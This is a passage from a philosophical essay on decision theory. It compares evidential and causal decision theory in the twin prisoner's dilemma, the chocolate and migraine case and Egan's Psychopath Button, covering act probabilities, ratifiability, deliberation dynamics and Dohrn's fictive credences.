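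Vavova compares this runner with one who will certainly train but has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to regard her own perseverance as a lottery, because whether she keeps training is up to her. She should still consider her record when she plans. Similarly, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit will arrange support and avoid trying in a stressful month.

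Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates an agent's predictions about her own act but does not rule them out. The agent has a probability for her act, but it has a different significance for her than for the bookmaker. Vavova sketches two ways to make this precise. The runner might be more confident of success than the known chance warrants, which would violate David Lewis's Principal Principle that one's probability should match the known chance. Or she might keep her probability at 30 per cent but hold it less firmly than she would a lottery's odds. Vavova does not claim to have worked out either proposal.

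Her objection does not undermine *a* in the twin game. By her own account, the complication arises to the extent that an act is hard to carry out, and defecting or cooperating takes no effort once the agent has decided. Even when an act is hard to carry out, she allows the agent to have a probability for it.

### A belief that helps to make itself true

James Joyce's view explains how an agent could have a probability for her act without taking it from her record. Suppose she has cooperated in 30 per cent of similar games and now decides to cooperate. For Joyce, her intention to cooperate is a belief that helps to make itself true. Her decision is much better evidence about what she will do than her record is, and once she has it, the record adds nothing. As Hájek summarises Joyce's position, her volition generates its own evidence, and she learns what she will do before anyone else because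 she is the one who decides it.

Liu and Price quote what Joyce calls the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, the principle that a rational agent, while deliberating, may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. They compare this with David Velleman's idea that agents have "epistemic freedom" about their own acts. This freedom depends on how reliably the agent carries out her decisions. Someone who decides to press a button can be nearly certain that she will press it, whereas Vavova's runner still has months to give up.

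In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) explains that an agent's option probabilities, before she has decided, are forecasts of what she will do. When she learns that an option is better than her present prospects, she becomes more strongly motivated to take it. Her present motives indicate what her motives will be when she finishes deliberating, and she is likely to act on those. So if she comes to see cooperating as a better option than she had thought, she should raise *a*. If she has a twin, she should also raise *t*, which may change her view of what cooperating would achieve.

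### Ratifiability and deliberation in steps

An agent's decision can therefore give her a reason to change it. Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for this in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, no alternative has a higher expected value. Causal theorists apply the test with causal expected values.

In the original twin game with an exact twin, defecting is ratifiable. If the agent has decided to defect, her twin is defecting too, and cooperating would pay her nothing instead of 1,000. Cooperating is not ratifiable, because an agent who has decided to cooperate is sure that her twin is cooperating too, so defecting would pay her more, 1,001,000. If a lone defector receives only 900,000, both options are ratifiable.

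Skyrms's model describes how an agent might arrive at a decision. For an agent who follows CDT and has a twin, it works as follows:

1. She starts with some value of *a* and works out *t* from it.
2. She uses *t* to calculate the causal expected value of each option.
3. She averages these values, weighting each by the probability that she will take the option. This average is the value of the status quo.
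4. She raises the probability of an option that is worth more than the status quo and lowers the probability of one that is worth less.
5. She works out *t* again and repeats the steps until she has no reason to change *a*.

In the original game, defecting is always worth 1,000 more than cooperating, so *a* falls towards 0. The value of defecting also falls, from 501,000 at *a* = 0.5 to about 1,000 at the end, because the agent becomes more confident that her exact twin will defect.

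With the prize of 900,000, *a* rises towards 1 if it starts above roughly 0.01, the point at which CDT's recommendation changes, and falls towards 0 if it starts below. An agent who starts at 0.5 ends up cooperating and receives 1,000,000, while one who starts at 0.005 defects and receives 1,000. The steps do not determine what the agent's starting value should be, although in this game it almost entirely determines how much she receives.

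### A game with no ratifiable option

In another game, the agent and her exact twin each go left or right. She is paid only if they go different ways:

| | Twin goes left | Twin goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent goes right** | 20 | 0 |

Let *a* now be the probability that she goes left, and *t* the probability that her twin does. Neither option is ratifiable. If she decides to go left, she is sure that her twin does too, and going right would get her 20. If she decides to go right, going left would get her 10.

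Because the twin is exact, *t* equals *a*. Going left has a causal expected value of 10(1 − *a*), and going right has one of 20*a*. Suppose she starts at one half and, at each step, changes *a* by one sixtieth of the difference between the two values:

| Probability of left | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.417 | 5.83 | 8.33 |
| 0.375 | 6.25 | 7.50 |
| 0.354 | 6.46 | 7.08 |
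| 0.333 (limit) | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The process settles where 10(1 − *a*) = 20*a*, at *a* = 1/3. A different revision rule would change the intermediate probabilities but not the final one. One of Skyrms's rules multiplies the probability of each option by its value divided by the value of the status quo. When the probability of left is one half, left is worth 5 and the status quo is worth 7.5, so the new probability of left is 0.5 × 5/7.5, which is already 1/3.

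She might ask why she should not simply go right at the start, when it looks twice as good. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, answers that an agent should not make a binding choice before she has processed all the available information about what her acts would cause. Her preference for going right is such information, since her twin must share it. Joyce also says in his earlier paper that she should act on her expected values only if they are consistent with strong confidence that she will choose the best option. Going right is the single best option only while *a* is above 1/3, and she is then less than two thirds confident that she will go right. Going left is the single best option only while she is less than one third confident that she will go left. At exactly 1/3 the options tie, so she can be certain of choosing a best one.

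But she is also certain that she and her twin will go the same way. Her joint distribution assigns probability 1/3 to both going left, 2/3 to both going right, and zero to the two outcomes that pay. She values each option at 6.67 even though she knows that she will receive nothing.

A causal theorist can reply that 6.67 measures the opportunity the agent has, not what she will win. There is a probability of 2/3 that her twin is going right, in which case going left would pay 10. The figure is correct even if she is sure to miss this opportunity. She will certainly regret whichever choice she makes. Frank Arntzenius, who built his own version of CDT on Skyrms's model, holds that a rational person should never be able to foresee such regret. Joyce rejects this principle for cases in which no option is ratifiable, because the agent would then regret anything she did. The causal theorist can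 also point out that EDT does no better here, since it assigns both options a value of zero and an agent who follows it receives zero.

This last defence fails if somebody offers the agent a small sum for her winnings before she moves. Suppose both players are offered 1 and can accept without affecting what the other wins. At least one of going left and going right has a causal expected value of 6.67 or more, whatever *t* is. An agent who follows CDT therefore refuses the offer and receives nothing, as she knew she would, while an agent who follows EDT accepts and receives 1.

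The causal theorist can still say that a friend who had seen the twin's move would advise the agent to refuse the money and go the opposite way from her twin. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows all of the friend's advice before hearing it, but here she knows only that the friend would tell her to refuse. Knowing this doesn't help her unless she also goes the opposite way from her twin, which she is certain she won't do. The left-right game is therefore a stronger challenge to CDT than the original twin game.

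### When the twin is only correlated

With a correlated twin, the model needs a further assumption. Suppose the agent thinks that each player will go left with probability 0.8 if the other goes left and 0.2 if the other goes right. These conditional probabilities fix *a* and *t* at one half, by Rabinowicz's point about conditional probabilities in both directions. If deliberation changes *a*, she has to revise her conditional probabilities in one direction or the other.

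In what Joyce calls free updating, she keeps her probabilities for the state given her act fixed, here *p* and *q*. In constrained updating, she keeps her probabilities for her act given the state fixed. In both cases the options tie when *t* is 1/3. With free updating, *t* is 1/3 when *a* = 2/9, because 0.8 × 2/9 + 0.2 × 7/9 = 1/3. With constrained updating, *t* is 1/3 when *a* = 0.4, because 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.4.

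Joyce connects free updating with a libertarian conception of free will, which holds that statistics about people like the agent do not bind her choice. He connects constrained updating with compatibilism, which holds that an act can be free even if earlier states partly cause it. He leans towards constrained updating but admits he has no principled argument against free updating. So even those who agree that *a* exists may disagree about its value at the end of deliberation.

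### Would it help to toss a coin?

Game theorists often deal with games like left-right by letting players randomise. Arntzenius and David Wallace propose a similar remedy in decision theory. The agent makes a mixed decision, which assigns probabilities to her options and lets chance pick one. Arntzenius and Wallace hope she will have no reason to regret this decision.

Joyce argues that this does not generally help. He uses Andy Egan's example of an agent with a gun aimed at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 because she would be tortured, and holding fire is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people like her have a brain lesion that makes them miss if they shoot. People with the lesion shoot 70 per cent of the time. The others shoot 10 per cent of the time and never miss. At first, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If she decides to shoot, the probability that she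 has the lesion rises to 0.75, and shooting is worth −5. If she decides not to, the probability falls to 0.125 and shooting is worth 7.5, so neither option is ratifiable.

She could instead let a fair coin decide, with the result independent of the lesion. Her decision to toss it is no evidence about her brain, so the probability of the lesion is still 0.3. Tossing the coin is worth 2, the average of 4 and 0, while shooting outright is worth 4. She would rather shoot than toss, so the mixed decision is not ratifiable either, and the same holds however the coin is biased. If she deliberates until the probability of the lesion is one half, all her options are worth zero, and so is any mixture of them. The coin is then acceptable but no better than picking an option herself. Joyce adds that somebody might penalise her for randomising, and that she could always ignore the result.

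Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, thinks that whether the remedy works depends on what a predictor can foresee. He imagines a game show with two closed boxes, one of which contains 100 dollars. The contestant keeps what is in the box she opens and gets an extra 10 dollars if she opens box A. The host tries to put the 100 dollars in the box she won't open.

If the host can foresee only the odds she chooses, she has a ratifiable mixed decision. She opens box A with probability 11/20, and a host who foresees these odds puts the money in box A with probability 9/20. Each box is then worth 55 dollars, and so is the mixture.

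If the host can foresee which box she will actually open, she never gets the 100 dollars. Her mixed decision is then worth only 11/20 of the 10-dollar bonus, or 5.50 dollars. But by the causal calculation, opening either box outright is still worth 55 dollars, so she has reason to abandon the mixture. Plommer shows that the same happens with any other odds. He traces the mistake in Arntzenius's proposal to the assumption that a mixture is worth the average of its parts, which holds only if the result of randomising is independent of where the money is.

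A twin who receives exactly the same inputs resembles the host who foresees the act. If the agent rolls a die and goes left on a one or a two, her twin's die must show the same number, so they again make the same choice. If the dice are independent, the twin is no longer exact, because the two players have different inputs. They then make different choices with probability 4/9, and the agent's expected winnings really are 2/9 × 10 + 2/9 × 20 = 6.67. If she follows EDT and expects her twin to choose the same odds as she does, she will prefer a fair coin, which gives 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 20 = 7.5. But a fair coin is not ratifiable for a causal agent, who would then rather go right for certain.

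Plommer nevertheless suspects that Arntzenius is right about the probabilities a rational agent should end with, and tentatively prefers Joyce's explanation of them. For Joyce, when an agent settles at 1/3, the figure measures how strongly she leans towards going left after taking everything into account. She has not decided to randomise, and she may then pick either option. She believes that people with her motives go left one time in three, but she need not believe that she herself will go left with probability 1/3. Since her twin has the same motives, this belief about such people could give her a *t* of 1/3. But if the final figure measures only the strength of a motive, it is not a probability that she will go left, and Levi and Spohn could accept it too.

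## Price's agent probabilities and the correlation with a copy

The no-probability thesis, which Huw Price defends with Liu, does not rule out *p* and *q*, and Price needs them because he favours EDT. He thinks they are the right weights as long as the agent assesses them as a deliberator, treating the act as her own free choice. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) calls such probabilities "agentive conditional probabilities", or agent probabilities for short. They can differ from an onlooker's, because an onlooker who sees a stranger cooperate must allow for every reason people have for cooperating, whereas the agent knows her own reasons.

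Price developed this view to defend EDT in cases where an act is a symptom of something bad but does not cause it. *Agency and probabilistic causality* (Price 1991) also uses the defence to protect probabilistic theories of causation from the "spurious" correlations in such cases. If the same defence removed the correlation between twins, *p* and *q* would be equal, and an agent who follows EDT would defect.

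### The chocolate case

Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have discovered that a pre-migraine state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, and that the chocolate itself does not cause migraines. Giving up chocolate would therefore not prevent Coco's migraines, and almost anyone would tell him to eat it.

Daniel Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, puts numbers on Price's example. A migraine is worth −100 to Coco and eating chocolate is worth 1. The state always leads to a migraine, and nothing else does. The probability that he is in the state is 0.9 if he eats, 0.2 if he abstains and 0.25 overall. Under EDT, eating is worth 1 − 90 = −89 and abstaining is worth −20, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Under CDT, which uses 0.25 for both options, eating is worth −24 and abstaining is worth −25.

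Price denies that EDT implies that Coco should abstain. Abstaining is usually a sign that someone is not in the state because most people who abstain have no craving for chocolate. Coco would abstain for a different reason, to avoid the bad news that eating would bring, and this reason explains his abstaining without reference to the state. The figure of 0.2 describes abstainers in general, but Coco would belong to a special subclass, as Arif Ahmed and Price also argued in 2012. Price had proposed in 1986 that a probability judgement should take account of all the relevant evidence available. Coco's evidence includes his reason, so he needs the probability of the state given that he abstains in order to avoid the news.

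According to Price, Coco cannot find out what this probability is, so he should ignore the correlation, as he ignores other unknown features of his situation. He should decide by what he does know, which is that he will enjoy the chocolate only if he eats it.

But ignorance alone does not support this conclusion. If *r* is the unknown probability, abstaining is worth −100*r*, and eating is better only if *r* is greater than 0.89. An agent who has no idea what *r* is might reasonably guess 0.5 and abstain. Price needs a positive reason to think that Coco is about as likely to be in the state if he abstains on these grounds as if he eats.

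### The tickle defence

An older argument, now known as the tickle defence, supplies such a reason. Brian Skyrms reported in 1980 that he had heard it independently from Frank Jackson, Richard Jeffrey, David Lewis and Isaac Levi. The "tickle" is an urge that an agent may notice in herself. If the pre-migraine state affects Coco's choice only by giving him a craving, and he can already feel the craving, then he learns nothing more about the state from his choice. The craving "screens off" the choice from the state, which means that the two are uncorrelated among people who have the craving, and also among people who don't.

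Suppose that 200 people in a thousand have the craving. Of these, 90 per cent are in the state, compared with 5 per cent of the other 800. Whether or not they are in the state, 90 per cent of people with the craving eat chocolate, and 10 per cent of people without it do.

| | In the state, among those who eat | In the state, among those who abstain |
|---|---|---|
| **With the craving** | 162 of 180 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
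| **Without the craving** | 4 of 80 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| **Everyone** | 166 of 260 (64%) | 54 of 740 (7%) |

Coco knows that he belongs in the top row, where abstaining is no news, although it looks like very good news in the bottom row. His *r* is 0.9, so abstaining is worth −90 and eating is worth −89.

Ellery Eells developed the defence furthest. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he argues that the evidential rule gives the correct prescriptions, both in the alleged counterexamples and in general, and that CDT and the dominance principle give the same ones. The dominance principle favours an option that is better whatever the state of the world, which in the twin game is defecting.

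Skyrms thought the defence covers many cases, but not enough of them. Lewis granted that it works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes complete knowledge of one's own motives, but he wanted decision theory to be useful to people who lack such knowledge too. Price answers that someone who abstains because she misreads the evidence has made a mistake about probabilities, and that we should not blame her decision rule for it. One can also stipulate that an agent has no tickle, but Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, thinks such examples are too unrealistic for us to rely on our intuitions about them. Price's and Horwich's replies are fairly convincing for medical cases, where the hidden cause comes before the agent's motives and affects her choice through them.

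### Treating the act as free

Price came to think that the tickle defence proceeds too much case by case, and he now prefers a general argument from the nature of deliberation. Suppose an agent's choice is correlated with a fact she could in principle learn beforehand. If she learnt it before choosing, she could do the opposite of what the correlation predicts, which philosophers call "bilking" the correlation. Price concludes that while she is deliberating, she cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle know before deciding. He finds the same idea in Frank Ramsey, who called his present action the only "ultimate contingency".

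He also offers a test that causal theorists can accept, which is whether the correlation would remain if a random device assigned people to the options. People assigned to abstain from chocolate would have as many migraines as people assigned to eat it, so Coco's agent probabilities for the state should be the same for both options. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on the predictor. A seer who foresees even what a random device will do would still reward people assigned to one box, so Price recommends taking one box. A more realistic predictor, who works from people's psychology, would be unable to predict random choices, so Price recommends taking both.

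Price proposes to call a correlation causal if it passes the test. An outcome would then depend causally on an act if an expert agent, while deliberating, would treat the act as evidence for the outcome. On this proposal, the one-boxer in the seer case causes the million to be in the box, so CDT and EDT both recommend leaving the thousand. Price also allows people to keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", provided they admit that CDT then recommends the wrong choice in such cases.

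Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, defend this with an example that Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill, and he can't find an ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add that saying the word costs him tuppence. It still seems wise for him to say it, although the letter is already in the envelope. A causal theorist who objects that causes never come after their effects must explain why rational action should always respect that rule. If she instead identifies causes by asking which acts would be rational means to an end, she can't use causes to decide whether it is rational to pay.

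Price also argues from Lewis's own views about chance. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin, winning 100 dollars for a correct bet on heads or 50 for a correct bet on tails. A reliable informant with foreknowledge tells her that the coin lands tails on 99 per cent of the occasions when she bets. Her expected winnings are then 1 dollar on heads and 49.50 on tails. Lewis agreed that such information should override the known chance, and Price asks why evidence should not override beliefs about causes in the same way. The later paper *Decision and foreknowledge* replies that decisions like this pose no new threat to a suitable version of CDT. Even if Price is right about the coin, the example only shows what to do with a correlation that persists when the agent chooses freely. It does not show whether the correlation with a twin would persist in that case.

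### An exact twin has the same motive

Suppose an agent considers cooperating with her exact twin because her cooperation would be good news about what the twin does. Her reason puts her in a narrower class of cooperators, as Coco's put him in a narrower class of abstainers. But the twin has gone through the same reasoning, so he is in the narrower class too. Whatever her reason for acting, the probability that the twin cooperates is 1 given that she cooperates for that reason, and 0 given that she defects for that reason. She knows both probabilities because she can work them out without any record of past pairs.

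Dohrn observes that Price's subclass argument fails for Newcomb's original problem, because everyone who takes one box can be expected to do so for the good news. The statistics therefore include no other kind of one-boxer for the agent to differ from. The argument fails more thoroughly with an exact twin, because even if some people cooperate out of kindness and others out of habit, each has a twin who cooperates for the same reason.

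The tickle defence also fails here. Coco's craving screens off his choice because the state influences the choice only through the craving. Exact twins share their motives, but they also share the process that turns them into a decision. If the agent knows her motives but has not yet worked out which act they lead to, her act will still be evidence of what the same process has produced in her twin. If she has worked it out, she is certain of her act, and the ratio formula gives her only one of *p* and *q*. She does not get two equal probabilities in either case, and Eells would need them to make EDT agree with dominance.

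Even if the agent knows her decision as well as her motives, this may not screen off the correlation between her act and the other's, if people can slip when they carry out a decision. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses an example of Bas van Fraassen's in which two prisoners' slips are highly correlated. Suppose both decide to stay silent, but each has a 5 per cent chance of confessing by mistake, and they always slip together. The agent's confession is then perfect evidence of the other's, even given her decision to stay silent. Such slips matter less for choosing between the options, since nobody can decide to slip.

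Price's 2011 paper does not discuss twins, and his random-assignment test can favor either cooperating or defecting, depending on how one applies it. If the device assigns only the agent's act, her twin reasons as before, and the assignment is no evidence about what the twin will do. The agent probabilities *p* and *q* are then equal, and EDT recommends defecting. If the device gives both players the same result, which it must do for them to keep receiving the same inputs, their acts still match and EDT recommends cooperating.

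Price's treatment of realistic predictors suggests the first way of applying the test, because a twin resembles a psychologist more than a seer. But if a device acts on only one player, the twin is no longer exact, so the device tests a different game. The bilking argument has the same weakness. If someone told the agent what her twin had done, she could do the opposite, but she would then have information that the twin lacked. Her ability to break the match then does not show that it would break when both are equally ignorant. So the second way of applying the test is better for an exact twin, and under it the agent should cooperate by Price's own standard. The subclass argument that Price shares with Ahmed depends on differences in motive, so it gives neither of them a reason to deny the correlation.

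On Price's account of causation, this result would require each player, while deliberating, to treat the other's act as an effect of her own. Oddly, two simultaneous acts in separate rooms would then cause each other. Price could avoid this by keeping the ordinary meaning of "cause" and accepting the exception to CDT.

### What freedom of choice excludes

Price might still insist that an agent who regards her choice as free must drop the correlation. In 1991 he argued that Coco does not have to accept that eating chocolate is correlated with the pre-migraine state whatever his reasons for eating or abstaining. His reason was that Coco must assume that whether he eats is up to him, and that his decision will depend in the usual way on his beliefs and desires.

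Dohrn objects that this overstates what freedom of choice excludes. If Coco is in the state, he enjoys chocolate more, which gives him a reason to eat it, so the state affects his choice through his deliberation. He can therefore regard his choice as free and still accept that if he eats, he is probably in the state. He doesn't know how likely he is to be in it if he abstains in order to avoid that news. Dohrn accepts for the sake of argument that this probability is inscrutable, but he sees no reason to say the same of the probability that Coco is in the state if he eats.

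Dohrn's other evidence is a case from Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths and thinks he is probably not one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he should not press it. If freedom required Paul to ignore the link between pressing and being a psychopath, he would have as much reason to press as Coco has to eat chocolate. Dohrn concludes that a free agent can take this link into account. Paul also knows that he will survive if he doesn't press, whatever his reason, because only pressing could kill him.

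The objection is stronger in the case of a twin. The agent and her twin act alike because they decide for the same reasons, not because their likeness pushes her towards an act she would otherwise have rejected. Price asks only that her decision depend on her beliefs and desires, and it can do so even if her twin is exact. Dohrn does not conclude that she should cooperate, since his remedy is to set the two conditional probabilities equal for the decision. His criticism of Price does not depend on that remedy.

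### An imperfect copy

Most twins are not exact, and a simple model shows how much likeness is needed. Suppose there is a probability *s* that the twin's reasoning matches the agent's, in which case they choose alike. Otherwise the twin cooperates with probability *c*, independently of what the agent does. Suppose also that the agent's choice is no evidence about whether their reasoning matches. Then

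*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*,

*q* = (1 − *s*)*c*,

and so *p* − *q* = *s*.

If the agent cooperates, the twin cooperates either because they match or by independent choice. If she defects, the twin can cooperate only by independent choice. With an exact twin, *s* is 1 and the formulas give *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. With a stranger whose reasoning has no connection with hers, *s* is 0 and both probabilities equal *c*.

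| *s* | *c* | *p* | *q* | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 800,000 | 201,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 640,000 | 41,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 510,000 | 491,000 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |

EDT recommends cooperating whenever *s* is greater than 0.001. The value of *c* changes how much the agent can expect to win but not which option is better, because by cooperating she gives up the same thousand whatever the twin does. In a game where the loss from cooperating depends on what the twin does, *c* also affects which option is better. With the jail terms in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, silence is better when 7*p* − 5*q* is greater than 3. This requires an *s* above about 0.33 if *c* is 0.5, and above about 0.41 if *c* is 0.1.

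Price's point about motives can still apply in this model if the chance of a match depends on what the agent does. Let *s*₁ be the probability of a match if she cooperates and *s*₂ the probability if she defects. The difference between *p* and *q* is then *s*₁(1 − *c*) + *s*₂*c*. Suppose she would cooperate only because she accepts EDT, while her sister has never heard of it, so that *s*₁ is 0. If *s*₂ is 0.6 and *c* is 0.5, the difference is still 0.3, and EDT still favours cooperating by a wide margin, because defecting would still be evidence that her sister defects. Dohrn finds the same asymmetry in Coco's case. For EDT to recommend defecting in the twin game, Price would need both *s*₁ and *s*₂ to be close to zero.

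### Evidence about the degree of likeness

How often two people choose alike is a poor guide to *s*. If 90 per cent of people cooperate, two strangers who choose independently will match 82 per cent of the time, since both cooperate in 81 per cent of cases and both defect in 1 per cent. A better estimate compares how often the partners of cooperators cooperate with how often the partners of defectors do. For these strangers, both figures are 90 per cent, so *s* is 0.

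Even this comparison can mislead. Suppose half the recorded pairs come from a trusting town, where each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and half from a suspicious town, where each does so with probability 0.1. Across the whole record, cooperators' partners cooperate 82 per cent of the time and defectors' partners 18 per cent, which suggests an *s* of 0.64. Within either town, however, cooperators' and defectors' partners cooperate at the same rate. An agent who knows that she and her partner both come from the trusting town should set both *p* and *q* at 0.9, so under EDT she should defect.

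Price and the tickle defence are right that the agent's *s* should measure only the correlation that remains once she has taken into account what she knows of her background and motives. Much of the likeness between siblings, colleagues or fellow prisoners may consist of a shared background that she already knows about. Ideally, she would consult a record of pairs who shared her background and had considered the same arguments. Few such records could exist, and the payoffs of the twin game make the task harder. To estimate a difference of 0.001 to within 0.001, when about half of all partners cooperate, she would need roughly two million cooperators and two million defectors.

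Price regards random experiments as the best, though fallible, guide in hard cases, since the randomising device may share an unnoticed cause with the outcome or disturb it. For twins, the experimenter also has to choose carefully what to randomise. If she assigns one player's act, she bypasses the reasoning the players share and will find no correlation even between exact copies. She could instead vary the arguments or payoffs she shows both players and check whether they change their minds together. But two people may respond alike to a larger prize because anyone would. The informative trials are those in which people like them are divided and nothing the agent knows about the pair settles the answer.

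Knowledge of how the twin works can replace a record of past games. If the agent knows that her twin is exact, *s* is 1, even if no such pair has ever played before. If she knows only that they have the same decision process, she must still consider whether a difference in the inputs, such as a noise in one room, could change the result. A small difference is unlikely to matter when the reasons for one option are overwhelming, but it may decide the outcome when the reasons for each option are nearly balanced. The same two players can therefore have a high *s* in one game and a low *s* in another.

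## Fictive credences used only for deciding

No matter how carefully an agent estimates her similarity to her twin, her *p* will usually be somewhat higher than her *q*, and according to EDT, she should then cooperate. Daniel Dohrn thinks such probabilities can be correct as beliefs and still be the wrong ones to use for deciding. In *Egan and Agents* (2015), he proposes that she replace them, for this decision only, with stipulated conditional probabilities that are equal across her options. He calls these fictive credences and regards the result as a modified form of EDT.

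His procedure has three steps:

1. Find a feature of the situation that matters to the agent and is correlated with her act, but is not an effect of it.
2. Suppose that the feature is present, then that it is absent, and check whether EDT would mislead her in both cases.
3. If it would, replace the probabilities of the feature given each option with a single number, by default their average, and then apply the evidential rule as usual.

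### Why Dohrn thinks the comparison must mislead

A sore throat is a sign of a cold, but it can have other causes, and some people with colds don't have one. Someone who uses her throat to judge whether she has a cold will therefore sometimes be wrong. Dohrn still sees no reason to ignore the evidence, because it is unlikely to mislead her on any given day.

Options are different, because the agent must treat every option as evidence to compare them. Coco is much more likely to be in the pre-migraine state if he eats chocolate than if he abstains. If he is in the state, EDT overvalues abstaining by counting it as a sign that he is well. If he is not in the state, EDT undervalues eating. Coco doesn't know which mistake he would be making, but he knows he would be making one of them. EDT would rate his options differently because of a difference in his health that he knows his choice can't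 cause.

An evidential theorist can resist this argument. Before going to bed, a patient may think that she probably has a cold if her throat is sore in the morning, and probably doesn't if it feels fine. One of these opinions points the wrong way in Dohrn's sense, whether or not she has a cold, yet both are reasonable. Coco's case differs only in that he ranks his options by such opinions. Calling this ranking misleading assumes the causal theorist's principle that he should compare his options while holding fixed everything he can't influence. Dohrn concedes that his test brings in an aspect of CDT, but he thinks it has a purely epistemic motivation, since nobody should knowingly let evidence mislead them.

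### An average in place of two probabilities

EDT is misleading here because three conditions hold together: Coco can't influence the state, he cares about it, and its probability differs between his options. He can't change his lack of influence, and changing how much he cares would misrepresent what he wants. Dohrn therefore changes the probabilities. Either probability might be the misleading one, so he treats them alike and uses their average, 0.55.

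| | Probability of the state if he eats | Probability of the state if he abstains | Value of eating | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | 0.9 | 0.2 | −89 | −20 |
| **Fictive credences** | 0.55 | 0.55 | −54 | −55 |
| **CDT** | 0.25 | 0.25 | −24 | −25 |

With fictive credences, eating the chocolate is better by 1, which is what it is worth to Coco. Any other credence would give the same difference if Coco used it for both options. He could use 0.9 for both, as Dohrn suggests for someone who agrees with Price that Coco can only guess the other probability.

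So this case supports setting the probabilities equal but gives no particular reason to use their average. It would be simpler to use Coco's unconditional probability of 0.25, which turns the calculation into CDT. Dohrn rejects this option because of the action it implies for Paul in Egan's Psychopath Button.

### The Psychopath Button

Egan published this case in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath. CDT uses this unconditional probability, so it recommends pressing the button that kills all psychopaths. But Paul is confident that only a psychopath would press it, so if he presses, he is probably about to die. Egan considers pressing irrational, and Dohrn reports that philosophers without training in decision theory strongly agreed in his informal polls. EDT recommends that Paul refrain, but it also seems to imply that Coco should give up chocolate.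 Dohrn wants a single rule that gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

In his numerical example, a world rid of psychopaths is worth 20 to Paul if he survives. Being killed is worth −100, being a psychopath is worth −10 in itself, and leaving everyone alive is worth 0. The probabilities are the same as Coco's: 0.9 that Paul is a psychopath if he presses, 0.2 if he refrains, and 0.25 overall.

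Paul's choice can't affect whether he is a psychopath, so EDT misleads him on that point just as it misleads Coco. But his choice does affect whether he dies. If he is a psychopath, EDT correctly implies that pressing would probably kill him and refraining would not. It exaggerates the danger only if he isn't one. Because EDT doesn't necessarily mislead Paul about the danger, Dohrn keeps the danger in the calculation and equalises only the probability of being a psychopath across the two options. If that probability is *x*, pressing is worth 20 − 130*x* and refraining −10*x*.

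| | Psychopath if he presses | Psychopath if he refrains | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | 0.9 | 0.2 | −97 | −2 |
| **Average** | 0.55 | 0.55 | −51.5 | −5.5 |
| **Risk-weighted** | 0.9 | 0.9 | −97 | −9 |

The last row is for a cautious agent. Paul misses a moderate benefit if he sets the probability too high and is not a psychopath, but he may die if he sets it too low and is one. Dohrn therefore lets him give more, or all, of the weight to the higher probability. Dohrn does not say how much caution is rational and requires only that the probability be the same for both options.

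This example does not produce the conflict between the two rules. Pressing is better only if *x* is below 1/6. At 0.25, CDT values pressing at −12.5 and refraining at −2.5, so Paul should refrain under CDT too. Changing the unconditional probability would not produce the conflict, since it must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. The conflict appears if the probability given refraining is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The unconditional probability can then be 0.15, which makes pressing worth 0.5 and refraining −1.5. The average is now 0.5, which makes pressing worth −45 and refraining −5, so Dohrn's rule still gives the answer he wants.

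*Egan and Agents* seems to have attracted little discussion. MaRDI, a portal for mathematical research data, lists only four works that cite it. But philosophers actively debate Egan's case, and some of their arguments undermine Dohrn's reason for preferring the average. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either. Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, argues that philosophers have put too much weight on untutored intuition about the Button, and that causal theorists can defend pressing with resources they already need for Newcomb's problem. If either is right, a causal theorist who accepts Dohrn's answer for Coco need not reject the same answer for Paul when it comes from the unconditional probability.

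Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Egan's case touches on an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence. Skyrms's model of deliberation provides one such connection. If Paul's probability of being a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.1 given that he doesn't, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath as he leans towards pressing. The options tie when that confidence reaches 1/6, where his probability of pressing is 1/12. CDT combined with this model therefore doesn't simply recommend pressing, but it doesn't forbid it either.

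Dohrn considers a less orderly version of the process, in which an agent learns from his own tendencies and can still change his mind. When Paul notices that he tends to refrain, he concludes that he is probably not a psychopath, so pressing looks better. He then tends to press, which makes refraining look better, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Dohrn proposes fictive credences to break this cycle.

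Caution could also be built into the decision theory instead of the probabilities. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon suggests that causal theorists who accept risk aversion can use a version of CDT that allows for it, and that this may make the Button less troubling for them. This seems cleaner than Dohrn's method. If Paul raises a probability because he fears the outcome, the number mixes how likely the danger is with how much he minds it.

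### The procedure applied to an exact twin

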